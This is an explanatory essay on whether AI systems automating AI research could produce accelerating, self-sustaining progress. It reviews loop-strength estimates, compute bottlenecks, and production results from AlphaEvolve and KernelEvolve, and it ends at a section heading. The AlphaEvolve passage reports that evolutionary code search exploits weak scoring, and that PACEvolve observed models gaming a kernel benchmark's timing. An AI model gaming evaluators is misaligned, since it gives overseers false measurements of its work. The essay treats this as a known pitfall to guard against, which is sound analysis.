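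Algorithmic efficiency could accelerate without broad capability accelerating if broad abilities depend on something that efficient algorithms do not supply, such as records of how people do their jobs. Each gain in efficiency would then add less and less to broad capability. If every 1% rise in efficiency reduced the effect of further gains on broad capability by 0.3%, the combined strength of the feedback loops would have to exceed 1.3, instead of 1, before broad capability accelerated too.

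Cunningham and colleagues admit that the distinction is too sharp. Skills that are easy to check, including much of mathematics and coding, may improve along with algorithm optimisation. The acceleration would then affect some parts of the economy and barely affect others. Progress in narrow skills could also spill over into other skills. For example, a system optimising only for a benchmark score might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with nearly everything.

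A feedback loop can stall because AI is likely to improve some of the procedures used to train a model much sooner than others. Suppose two necessary procedures each take 50 hours of a chip's time, and AI can speed up only one. Making that one ten times faster reduces the total from 100 hours to 55. Another tenfold improvement reduces it only to 50.5, and no further work on that procedure can bring the total below 50. Progress speeds up for a while and then stalls until AI can improve the other procedure.

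Cunningham and colleagues think such "growth spurts" are very likely. They expect AI to help most where checking a result takes little compute, as in making inference faster, and less with new network designs, which researchers must test in training runs that use a lot of compute. A rapid gain on one kind of task is therefore weak evidence that the whole loop has passed the threshold.

### Money, chips and data

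The calculation of 0.56 leaves out economic loops, in which revenue from better models pays for chips and data. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) study these loops together with technological ones, in which research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive. They find that growth becomes faster than exponential if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

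A grid can combine the loops, with a row and a column for each stock that grows, such as algorithmic efficiency, data and the different kinds of compute. Each cell shows how strongly a rise in one stock speeds up the growth of another. A single number, the grid's dominant eigenvalue, measures the loops' combined strength, and growth accelerates if it is above 1. This extends the earlier condition from one stock to several.

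Cunningham and colleagues apply the method to AI companies, on the assumption that spending on chips and data rises in proportion to output. The condition then has three parts, which must add up to more than 1:

- the core loop through better algorithms
- the loop in which better models pay for training compute and data, which make models better still
- the loop in which better models pay for experiment and inference compute, which produce better algorithms

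It matters whether output means a country's GDP or a single company's revenue. The core loop's value is 0.56, which is 0.44 short of the 1 at which it would sustain itself. Using the earlier figure of 6.5 points, training compute alone would close that gap if each ECI point raised a company's spending by about 7%. Each year, AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled and ECI scores have risen by something like 15 points, so revenue has grown by about 7% per point.

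That threshold is surprisingly easy to reach, but the comparison makes the feedback look stronger than it is. Better models did not cause all of the growth in revenue, since customers also took time to adopt models that already existed. Investors, not customers, have provided most of the companies' budgets. And although a single company can buy more chips without much effect on their price, all of the companies buying more at once would raise it substantially. The link is far weaker for the whole economy. In a 2026 survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten of more than 5,000 executives reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

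If AI progress accelerated mainly because sales paid for more chips, it would resemble a very fast industrial boom, and it could happen without AI researchers getting any better at choosing experiments.

Davidson and colleagues run a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and 5% automation in other sectors, the simulated economy reaches a singularity within six years, meaning a date at which the equations give infinite output. Since real output cannot be infinite, the result is better read as growth that would keep accelerating until something outside the equations stopped it. They find that bottlenecks do not change the conclusion if the automation of tasks advances quickly enough.

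In the simulation, software research is assumed to be fully automated from the start, which explains most of the dramatic result. The six-year figure therefore can't be used to estimate how long it would take to reach full automation.

### What happens after full automation

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson also begin with full automation, but they leave out money and hold the amount of hardware fixed to examine whether better software alone could keep progress accelerating.

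In a toy model of the feedback loop, identical AI researchers write papers, and enough papers double the efficiency of the software, so twice as many researchers fit on the same hardware. Each researcher writes one paper a month. The model starts with one researcher, and the first doubling takes two papers, so it takes two months. Suppose each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last. Two researchers then need three months to write six papers, and four need four and a half months to write 18. The number of researchers keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

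Progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last, because the number of researchers doubles each time. If each doubling takes one and a half times as many papers, for example, two researchers need a month and a half to write three papers, and the doubling after that takes a little over a month. Each doubling takes a quarter less time than the one before, so any number of them fits within eight months of the start.

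Eth and Davidson express this as r, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of the total research done so far. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. Using Epoch AI's analysis, which counts human researchers as the input, they report a central estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, a common method of optimisation, and 3.5 for programs that solve logical puzzles known as satisfiability problems.

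These figures make acceleration plausible but don't show that it would happen. The range for image recognition extends below 1, and most of the evidence is about software very different from a language model. The image recognition figure also measures how efficiently people could train systems, whereas the toy model depends on how efficiently the company can run them.

Even a loop below the threshold could produce a sudden burst of progress, though the progress would already be slowing down. If the first doubling took a month and r were 0.7, each doubling would take 35% longer than the one before, but software would still improve about 30-fold in just under a year. Forethought compares this very roughly with the current yearly improvement in the best AI systems from all sources.

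Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulate this in more detail. They let r range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and gradually reduce it as software approaches its efficiency limit. They estimate about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate after full automation. They also estimate about a 60% chance that software improvements would compress more than three years of total AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten years into the same period.

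They describe their model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation with massive uncertainties. One important assumption is that AI labour can substitute for experiment compute to the same degree when there is vastly more labour per chip. If experiments become a tighter bottleneck as the AI workforce grows, r will fall sooner than they assume.

In October 2026, the author Ramez Naam estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. That puts its present strength at about 0.1 to 0.2, well below the 0.56 that follows from Cunningham and colleagues' figures and the median of 1.2 that Davidson and Houlden use.

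The three estimates differ less in their mathematics than in what they measure:

| | State of research | How much AI adds to research | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Today, partly automated | Staff reports of a fourfold uplift | About 0.56 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Fully automated, fixed compute | AI labour grows in proportion to software | Median 1.2 |
| Naam | Today, with doubts about full autonomy | Output measured inside companies | About 0.1 to 0.2 |

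Cunningham and colleagues' return to research of 1 is close to the values in the Forethought work, so they differ less on diminishing returns than on how much research a better model adds. Davidson and Houlden assume that doubling the level of software doubles the supply of researchers' labour, because in their scenario AI provides all of it. Today a better model helps with only some tasks and people do the rest, so the same improvement adds much less. Automating the remaining tasks would strengthen the loop, so the low estimate for today and the higher estimate for full automation could both be right.

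Naam disagrees with Forethought more directly, because he doubts that even fully autonomous self-improvement would lead to runaway growth without a major conceptual breakthrough. He emphasizes how much AI-assisted researchers get done. At OpenAI, for example, each researcher's use of tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. He takes this as a sign of sharp diminishing returns.

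That evidence is a good reason to distrust measures of how much code or text AI produces. It is weaker evidence about full automation, because a shortage of chips or of people to direct the work may have limited the number of experiments. More chips would remove the first limit and more capable models would remove the second, but we can't tell from Naam's figures which mattered more. His estimate is also within the range that Cunningham and colleagues' formula gives when the uplift is smaller or applies only to labour. A better measurement of uplift would settle much of the disagreement about today's loop, but not about what comes after it.

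### How fast an accelerating loop could go

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) describes the loop with a number much like the reproduction number of an epidemic. It is the gain in research productivity from an improvement, multiplied by the fraction of that gain that survives the development process, and divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. The effect of a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1, and dies away if it is below 1. Passing this threshold does not determine how quickly any of this happens.

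The surviving fraction accounts for what is lost between a good suggestion and a better model. If models propose twice as many useful changes but the company can review and test only half of them, the extra proposals add nothing. Burtsev points out that this fraction can be high even when people do much of the work, if they check and use the models' contributions efficiently. It can be low in a highly autonomous system whose results often fail testing.

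Each cycle also takes time, since the company has to train a new model. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a cycle of six months, the extra effect of an improvement can grow by at most 20% every six months. Even at that rate, it takes almost two years to double. Hiring more researchers or buying more chips can't make it grow faster than this unless doing so also shortens the cycle.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord calls this delay the generation time and shows that growth can approach infinity at a fixed date only if the generation time rapidly approaches zero. He concludes that such growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, and that there is a neglected class of growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity.

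In Forethought's toy model, the later doublings take days and then hours. If each doubling required a new training run of at least a month, the sequence could not finish within eight months. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also shorten training runs, and Davidson and Houlden find that their broad conclusions hold when some software progress goes towards faster training. This supports a large acceleration, but Ord's objection to an infinite one still stands, because a training run and the tests after it will always take some time.

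Burtsev also shows how an accelerating loop can end. In his model, research gets harder without limit as a method of building AI approaches its best possible performance, so the reproduction number eventually falls below 1. A new kind of method could raise it again. Davidson and Houlden's limit on software has a similar effect, but they place it 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first fully automated system, which leaves room for a great deal of progress first.

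Companies also learn from one another, which can push the industry past the threshold before any single company reaches it. For example, two companies might each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own and gain a further 0.4 from the other's published results, tools and former staff. Together they would have a reproduction number of 1.1 and accelerate, though neither would alone. Estimates based on one company, such as the 0.56 from Anthropic's figures, could therefore be too low for the industry.

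In Burtsev's basic model, doubling the staff and chips makes AI progress faster but leaves the reproduction number unchanged. A chart of AI progress therefore can't show on its own whether the feedback loop sustains itself. Heavy spending can produce fast progress even when the loop is weak, and a loop that has only just passed the threshold can look like ordinary growth for years. Telling these cases apart requires measuring how much each generation of models helps to produce the next, and how much harder the work has become in the meantime.

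## Separating better researchers from more experiments

The loop strength of 0.56 came from a calculation that combined people, AI workers and experiment compute into one quantity, research effort. That quantity can rise because researchers choose better experiments or because they run more of them. The AI Futures Model, which a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project released in December 2025, separates the two. Its builders wanted to forecast when AI will automate AI research and how fast progress would be afterwards. They define research effort as

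research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Research taste here means skill at setting directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results, which covers nearly all of researcher quality. Doubling either research taste or the number of experiments doubles research effort, which then raises algorithmic efficiency according to a version of the Jones equation.

The two factors have different limits. Throughput depends on chips as well as labour, so a company with a fixed number of chips can raise it only so far. AI taste also depends partly on chips, because in the model more training compute gives an AI better taste. But better algorithms can improve taste even when the number of chips is fixed, up to a limit the builders place on it.

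### What automated coding adds when chips are fixed

Throughput depends on experiment compute and on coding labour, which comes from both people and AI. As AI improves, the share of coding tasks it can do rises along an S-shaped curve, and the tasks that still need people slow down the rest. Adding coders also brings diminishing returns. In the model, 100 times as many coders working in parallel achieve about as much as the original team would working ten times as fast.

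The builders combine the two inputs with a standard formula from economics, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

throughput = [a × compute^ρ + (1 − a) × labour^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The parameter a sets the weight of compute, and ρ sets how easily labour and compute can replace each other. If ρ is 1, they are perfect substitutes. If ρ is 0, extra labour always raises throughput, but by less and less. If ρ is below 0, compute sets a limit on throughput that no amount of labour can exceed. The builders' median estimate of ρ is −0.155.

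Suppose ρ is −0.2, the two inputs have equal weight, and the company's chips stay the same. Throughput then rises as follows.

| Coders, compared with today | Equivalent speed of today's team | Experiment throughput |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.8 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 6.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10.4 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 32 |

The first hundredfold increase in coders nearly triples throughput, but the third raises it by only about 75%. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives a similar limit of about 30 for the same value of ρ, even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI workers.

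The builders assume diminishing returns to experiment compute as well, so doubling it raises the ceiling by about 57%.

Nobody knows how much perfect, unlimited coding labour would speed up research. The model's builders give a 90% range of 2 to 201 times. An earlier model by the same group left out experiment compute, and including it made the forecast date for superhuman coding about a year later.

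METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, reduces the AI Futures Model from 33 parameters to eight. Kwa sets ρ to 0, which removes the ceiling. He notes that the AI Futures range for ρ includes 0, but that the model's builders preferred a negative value because, with ρ at 0, a company with unlimited chips and its present staff would make infinitely fast progress, which they found implausible. Kwa finds this less implausible, because a company with unlimited compute might build superintelligence within days or weeks and then use it to do the rest.

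He also argues that the choice matters little over the period he studies, because the ratio of labour to compute changes by a factor of only 10 to 100. The example above partly supports this. When labour becomes ten times as effective, throughput rises 2.8-fold with ρ at −0.2 and 3.2-fold with ρ at 0. When labour becomes 100 times as effective, throughput rises 6-fold and 10-fold respectively. A company could therefore automate much of its coding before it could tell from its own records which version was right.

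### When taste alone could sustain acceleration

In the model, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile of taste gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher at an AI company. The logarithm of taste is normally distributed, so each standard deviation above the median multiplies taste by about 1.5.

Each doubling of effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) raises AI taste by the same fraction of a standard deviation. Models replace the researchers they surpass, and the company's taste is the average across the remaining human researchers and the models. This average rises slowly while models replace only the weakest researchers, and much faster once they surpass nearly all of them.

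To see whether taste alone could sustain acceleration, the builders imagine a company that has fully automated its research, has a fixed number of chips and gains nothing more from faster coding. Better algorithms produce a model with better taste, which finds better algorithms. At their median settings, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency raises taste by about 19%, but the company then needs about 24% more research effort to keep efficiency growing at the same percentage rate. Progress therefore slows by roughly 5% with each doubling, which corresponds to a loop strength of about 0.79, not far below the threshold.

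In 38% of the builders' simulations, taste improves faster than the problems get harder, so taste alone makes progress accelerate. In the others, the company can still make rapid progress because its supply of chips grows and coding automation still contributes. In the median simulation, superintelligence arrives about five years after AI fully automates coding.

These results depend on numbers that the builders openly describe as partly guesswork. The table shows where some of the main ones come from.

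| Parameter | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| How well labour replaces experiment compute (ρ) | −0.155 | Judgement about extreme cases, such as unlimited coders |
| Taste of a top researcher compared with the median | 3.7 times | Mostly judgement |
| How fast AI taste improves | About 19% per doubling of effective compute | How quickly AI passed through the human range on other measures |
| Taste of the first AI that can replace all coders | Varies between simulations | Judgement |

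How fast AI's research taste improves is the most important assumption about the period after coding is automated, and the hardest to justify. AI took a few decades to go from weak to expert human play in chess and progressed through other skills much faster, but choosing experiments may not resemble any of these skills. Researchers have begun to measure models' research judgement directly, but so far only on fairly narrow decisions.

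The assumed shape of the curve also matters. A survey with 12 responses gives it some support within the human range. Beyond that range, the same curve would give an AI model nine standard deviations above the median about 50 times the median researcher's taste. The builders include an upper limit on taste that reduces such figures, but nobody knows whether ideas 50 times as good exist.

Averaging everyone's research taste may undervalue the best people. A research director's decisions affect a whole team's experiments, so replacing the director with AI could have a larger effect than you would expect from the average, and replacing a few weak junior researchers could have a smaller one.

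### Counting a better model as more workers

Cunningham and colleagues suggest a simpler way to handle quality, which is to convert it into quantity:

effective AI labour = K × C^γ

K is the inference compute that runs the AI workers, C is their capability, and γ (gamma) sets how much compute a given gain in capability is worth. C is defined as e^ECI, so each extra ECI point multiplies capability by e (about 2.718) and effective labour by e^γ.

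They put γ at 0.15 to 0.3, so a gain of one ECI point is worth as much as having 16 to 35% more AI workers. Their earlier check based on spending used the same range. Doubling inference compute doubles the number of workers. To get the same benefit from a better model, a company would need a gain of 2.3 ECI points if γ is 0.3, or 4.6 points if γ is 0.15.

The difference between the two values of γ has a large effect over several generations of models. Across the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, for example, the formula implies that one copy of the newer model does the work of about 11 copies of the older one if γ is 0.15, and about 120 if γ is 0.3.

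Cunningham and colleagues say this estimate is out of date. It comes from a 2023 report by Villalobos and Atkinson on the trade-off between training a better model and running a model for longer. Companies now train models specifically to reason at length, which may have changed that trade-off considerably. The calculation also divides one study's figure by another's, although the studies used different tasks and different generations of models. Epoch AI changed the statistical method behind the ECI in November 2026, so anyone using γ should check it against the new scores.

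A constant exchange rate also implies that enough copies of any model can match any other. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, point out that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably have had little impact on the world. They conclude that there is very little data on whether a worker who is twice as smart is as useful as two workers. The formula is therefore more reliable for comparing models a few points apart than models from different eras.

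The exchange formula and the AI Futures Model can give similar results for small improvements when chips are plentiful. They differ most when a company already has as many coders as its chips can usefully support. If a better AI model only counts as extra labour, it adds almost nothing at that point, just as extra coders would. This is why the limit of 30 applied even to superintelligent workers. But if taste multiplies throughput, an AI model with 20% better taste still raises research effort by 20%, because the company learns more from the experiments it can already run.

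The second view seems closer to how research works, at least for decisions about which experiments to run. A good researcher can avoid a week-long run that is unlikely to teach much, which saves compute as well as labour. But much of what a more capable model does has less to do with choosing experiments. If the model mostly writes code with fewer mistakes, it is reasonable to count it as extra coding labour.

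### Can labour replace experiment compute?

The limit on throughput depends on how well thought can substitute for experiments. Careful researchers may learn as much from one small trial as careless ones learn from several large trials. But researchers eventually have to use chips to test whether an idea works in a large model.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied the past behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by buying much more compute per employee, that would suggest that compute can partly substitute for people. If they barely changed the ratio, research probably needs both together.

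The elasticity of substitution is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. Labor and compute are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. The AI Futures Model's ρ of −0.155 is equivalent to an elasticity of about 0.87, so the two are slight complements in that model.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity in two ways from the same 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The first estimate, which used the total compute available for research, was 2.58, which means labour can replace experiment compute quite easily.

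In the second, they counted how many experiments of nearly frontier size a company could run. A company with ten times as many research chips can't run more of them if its frontier model is also ten times as large. This gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would add nothing unless the company could also run more near-frontier experiments.

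If the elasticity is above 1, a rapidly growing AI workforce might make progress accelerate even with a fixed number of chips. If it is below 1, the fixed supply of chips would eventually hold progress back. Progress could then accelerate only if past discoveries alone made new ones easy enough to find, in which case a constant number of human researchers could have produced the same acceleration. Whitfill and Wu think this is fairly implausible.

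Each version has a serious weakness. If the first were right, adding the size of the frontier model to the calculation should not have changed the answer, but the answer changed completely. The second relies heavily on research compute, which Whitfill and Wu could not observe. They assumed it was one third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This effectively held the number of near-frontier experiments constant, although that number was one of the inputs whose effect they were trying to measure. In Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI that year, most research compute was used outside the final training runs, which fits badly with a ratio of one third.

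The other data are also rough. The employee counts include staff who do no research, and the wage figures come partly from job advertisements and salary websites. The data cover only four companies, all of which grew quickly over the same decade, so it is hard to separate a response to prices from the general growth of the industry.

The first estimate also ignores that better algorithms can make experiments cheaper, just as cheaper chips do. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months and experiments benefit fully, the effective price of compute fell much faster than Whitfill and Wu assumed, and the companies' response to the price drop looks weaker. Correcting for this lowers the elasticity from 2.58 to about 0.89. That is very close to the AI Futures Model's value, but it depends on another assumed growth rate, so it is hardly independent confirmation.

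Ho and Whitfill use shares of research spending to separate the contributions of labour and compute. They estimate that at OpenAI between 2022 and 2025, compute grew about 3.7-fold a year, staff about 2.3-fold and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. They guess that about two thirds of research spending went on compute. These figures imply a return to research of just under 1 when both inputs grow. If only labour grows, the return in their basic model falls by two thirds, to about 0.3.

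That reduction is large enough to change the answer. Ho and Whitfill also estimated returns from the number of published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates were above 1, but dividing them by three puts them all below 1. The reduction depends on the assumption that a company's spending on each input reflects how much that input contributes, which is true only if the company divides its budget well and the proportions stay much the same after automation.

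### Experiments that could settle it

Cunningham and colleagues propose randomly assigning research teams different amounts of labour and experiment compute, then comparing their progress. If doubling either labour or compute alone helps only a little, but doubling both helps greatly, the two inputs are complements. Random assignment would avoid a problem with company records, in which the teams with the most chips may have received them because their work was already going well.

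Such a trial would be expensive because it would take researchers and chips away from other work. A company could spend less by using AI agents in place of people. It could spend even less by asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their guesses would be much weaker evidence, but they would come from people who make these choices every week.

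Ho and Whitfill propose testing whether researchers can find important algorithms without much compute by randomly assigning them compute budgets and counting the useful innovations each group finds. They also suggest testing how well methods that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. If most do, researchers can do much of their work on small models, and compute is less of a bottleneck than it appears. Only a few companies could test this at the largest scale, because doing so requires a frontier training run.

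None of these designs measures taste, since they change the number of workers or chips but not researchers' skill. To measure taste, a company would also need to vary the model. For example, it could give an older and a newer model the same budget and the same list of possible experiments, then have the same engineers run the experiments each model chose. If the company learned more from the newer model's choices, faster coding could not explain the difference.

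### Two uses of the same saving

Suppose a company has 1,000 units of research compute a year. It spends 100 on the final training run of its next model and 900 on experiments, which is roughly how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024. Its engineers then find a way to train the same model with 10% less compute, which frees 10 units.

The company could still use all 100 units on the final run and get a stronger model. That run would have about 11% more effective compute, which would add roughly 0.7 ECI points on Cunningham and colleagues' figures. By their exchange formula, this gain is equivalent to having 11 to 23% more AI workers. In the AI Futures Model, the same increase in effective compute would raise AI taste by about 2.6%, which would help if the new model chose experiments.

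Alternatively, the company could train the original model and put the 10 units into experiments, which would increase the units for experiments from 900 to 910, or by about 1.1%. With the AI Futures Model's diminishing returns, throughput would rise by at most 0.7%, and no one would be better at choosing which experiments to run.

The stronger model looks like the better use of the extra 10 units here, but that result depends on how the company divided its budget. If it had spent only 100 units on experiments, the extra 10 would have raised throughput by up to 6%, more than twice the gain in taste. The company would also have to wait for the stronger model to finish training, whereas it could run more experiments straight away.

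The company has this choice whether its engineers achieved the saving by writing a faster kernel, finding a better training algorithm or removing useless text from the training data. It can use the saving from a faster kernel to train a larger model that is a more capable researcher, or use a new algorithm to run more of the same experiments. The earlier classification of infrastructure code as "mainly speed" therefore describes its most direct effect, which the company's later decisions can change.

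The size of the saving can still depend on its source. A faster kernel may speed up the 900 units of experiments as well as the final run. If all the experiments used 10% less compute, throughput could rise by about 7% without the company giving up the stronger model. A method that works only in very large runs would not provide this extra gain.

A stronger model raises researcher quality only if a company uses it for research and it has better judgement. More experiments can also raise researcher quality later, if they lead to a discovery that makes the next model a better researcher.

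### Could speed be enough?

A feedback loop could, in principle, sustain itself through speed alone. So even if the way a saving is used determines whether quality rises, the uses that improve researchers may not be the only ones that matter in the long run. Speed may be more than the ordinary benefit that every science gets from better tools.

Suppose better algorithms reduce the compute needed for every experiment and every AI worker by the same proportion. When efficiency doubles, the company can run twice as many experiments and twice as many workers on the same chips. Because both double, it doesn't matter how poorly labour and compute substitute for each other. If the elasticity of new improvements with respect to research effort is 0.6, and the direct elasticity with respect to past efficiency is 0.5, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates, even though no researcher, human or AI,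 has become better at choosing experiments.

Forethought similarly argues that a fixed number of chips might support a growing number of experiments, because algorithmic improvements have made experiments more efficient in the past.

How far this could go depends partly on the size of the experiments. If companies use each gain in efficiency to build more capable models, and have to test new ideas on models nearly as capable, each test keeps using about the same share of their chips. They could avoid this for a while by experimenting on models of a fixed capability, which would take less and less compute as efficiency improved. But the improvements they found might not work in more capable models.

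The compute needed for small experiments has also fallen more slowly than the compute needed for large ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates by Gundlach and colleagues that algorithmic efficiency in the first stage of training has improved about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. If this continues, a company's AI models will improve faster than its capacity for small experiments, and the assumption that both inputs grow together will be wrong.

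Some speed improvements, such as more efficient kernels, have fixed limits. Algorithms have more room to improve, but experiments still take time, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. As Ho and Whitfill put it, even infinitely many copies of an outstanding researcher could not make infinite progress in five minutes.

Running experiments faster might also make researchers better, because they learn which experiments are worthwhile by running them. On this view, taste comes from experience, which partly goes out of date as models grow and methods change. A researcher who knew what worked in 2020 may have poor instincts about today's models. Running more experiments would keep that experience current, and a company could also use records of the experiments to train AI researchers.

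The AI Futures Model leaves this out, because AI taste there depends only on effective compute. If the argument is right, faster infrastructure code would improve taste as well as throughput, and the two factors would be harder to separate than multiplying them suggests. Taste would also share some of throughput's limits. A company with fixed chips can produce only a limited number of results to learn from, so its researchers would eventually have to learn more from each one, which is itself an improvement in researcher quality.

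A research speedup can have very large effects even if it doesn't sustain itself. METR's simpler model has no separate term for research taste, and AI never fully automates the work in it, yet research output rises 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035 in most of its simulations. Kwa describes the model's parameters as basically educated guesses. Much of the increase comes from outside the feedback loop, because he assumes compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that.

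Automation alone contributes much less. In Kwa's model, when AI does 99% of the tasks, people concentrate on the remaining 1%, and research labour becomes 100 times as effective. With a labour exponent of 0.2, which is within the range he assumes, that multiplies research output by only about 2.5 if compute stays the same.

Quality is therefore not the only thing that matters. A company that reached the thirtyfold limit in the earlier example would do a year's research in about 12 days, even if its researchers' taste never improved. But with a fixed number of chips, it would get no faster unless experiments kept needing less compute or researchers learned more from each one.

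## Production records of AI-written infrastructure code

Faster infrastructure code lets a company run more experiments on the chips it already owns. Google and Meta use AI to write some of this code and have published their gains, so this form of feedback can be judged partly on production results.

Infrastructure code works at several levels. A job scheduler decides which machine runs which task. Training software splits a large model across many chips and moves data between them. Serving software runs the finished model for users or AI workers. On each chip, a training run repeats the same few kernels an enormous number of times.

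### Why AI search suits this code

An engineer can check a change to infrastructure code by running the old and new versions on the same task and comparing their speed and output, without training a new model.

*Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives two more reasons why AI suits this work. The code that matters is often short, so people can understand what the AI wrote. Researchers can also often test a change in a simulator, which is much cheaper than using the real system.

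Researchers gave ten problems from computer systems research to three open-source programs that use language models to search for better code. Most searches took a few hours, and none cost more than about $30. One problem was to spread the parts of a language model across chips so that no chip had too much work. The search produced a method that balanced the load as well as a company's own software did and ran 13 times as fast. On two of the ten problems, all three programs did worse on average than the human solution when using GPT-5.

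### How AlphaEvolve works

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is the best-known system of this kind. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain that an engineer first supplies a working program, which can be crude, and marks the parts that the system may change. The engineer also writes an evaluator, a piece of code that runs any version of the program and gives it a score. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

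1. It takes an earlier version of the program from a database and puts it in a prompt, along with other versions and their scores.
2. A language model proposes a change to the code.
3. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it. Candidates can face cheap tests first, so that only promising ones reach the expensive tests.
4. The new version and its score go into the database, which supplies the next prompts.

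The database keeps varied programs as well as the best ones, because a mediocre program may contain an idea that later leads to a better one. The original system used two language models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the faster one, produced most of the proposals, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally suggested better ones.

AlphaEvolve can only work on problems that a computer can score automatically, and its search will exploit any weakness in the scoring. For example, if a timing script runs a kernel repeatedly without clearing the chip's cache (a small, fast memory), the data may already be there on later runs, making the kernel look faster than it would be in normal use. *PACEvolve* (2026), which describes a similar system, reports modifying the timing script of a public kernel benchmark to address this problem and models that gamed the score.

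### Google's results

In May 2025, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reported four uses of the system inside the company:

- A new rule for scheduling jobs in Google's data centres had been in use for over a year and recovered, on average, 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources.
- A better way to divide up large matrix multiplications made an important Gemini kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.
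- Changes to low-level instructions made a version of FlashAttention, a kernel that language models use to relate words to one another, up to 32.5% faster.
- A change to an arithmetic circuit for Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, removed unnecessary bits.

The kernel work took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort. It was also a small feedback loop, because Gemini models proposed the code that made Gemini cheaper to train.

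Google chose these targets deliberately. Novikov told VentureBeat, in *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*, that the team tries to find critical pieces where a speed-up would have the most impact. Other parts of the system may therefore offer smaller savings.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a core part of the company's infrastructure. In two days, it helped find better rules for what to keep in a cache, work that previously took people months. It also reduced the extra data that Spanner, Google's large database system, writes to storage by 20%. Its ideas for compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions, reduced the storage that software takes up by nearly 9%. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time.

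The update also says that Google now regularly uses AlphaEvolve in TPU design, and that one of AlphaEvolve's circuits has gone into the next generation of chips. A better circuit can raise the maximum speed of every kernel that runs on the chip, but only once the chip has been manufactured. Neither announcement says how much faster or cheaper the circuit makes the chip.

### Meta's kernels

Meta's main problem was the number of kernels it needed. It runs more than 1,500 models to choose which advertisements people see, using NVIDIA, AMD and its own MTIA chips. A kernel that is fast on one chip may be slow on another or fail to run. According to *KernelEvolve* (2025), writing a good version for one type of chip takes an expert two to eight weeks, and new hardware arrives every 12 to 18 months.

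The system, also called KernelEvolve, works much like AlphaEvolve. An engineer names an operation, a chip and a performance target. A language model writes candidate kernels, and the system tests them and uses the results to guide the next attempts. A kernel scores zero if it gives wrong answers; otherwise, its score is the running time of a standard version divided by its own.

KernelEvolve also gives the language model the reason a kernel is slow, for instance that it spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. No public language model has learned to program MTIA chips, so the system finds the relevant parts of Meta's internal manuals and adds them to the prompt. It saves successful methods for later searches.

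Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026) reports that kernel development now takes hours instead of weeks. One advertising model handled over 60% more requests on the same NVIDIA chips, so each request took over 37.5% less chip time, a far larger saving than the 1% at Google. Another model trained over 25% faster on MTIA chips.

Meta says the NVIDIA model already used highly optimized kernels, including some from NVIDIA's own libraries. But those libraries focus on common operations, while Meta's models also use hundreds of unusual ones, which leaves more room for improvement. Each of the two results comes from a single model, and Meta's announcement gives no average for its other models.

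Without some kernels, a model can't run properly on a chip. If even one operation has no kernel, Meta may have to run that part of the model on separate servers, which adds 10 to 20 milliseconds of network delay. KernelEvolve can write the missing kernels, so Meta can start using new chips sooner.

Training advertising models faster helps Meta's business more directly than it helps AI research, because those models do not write kernels. KernelEvolve relies on general models such as Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 to write them. Meta does use records of KernelEvolve's past searches to train smaller models that specialise in writing kernels. This creates a feedback loop, but a narrow one, because the specialised models are trained only to write better kernels.

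### The ceiling on a single kernel

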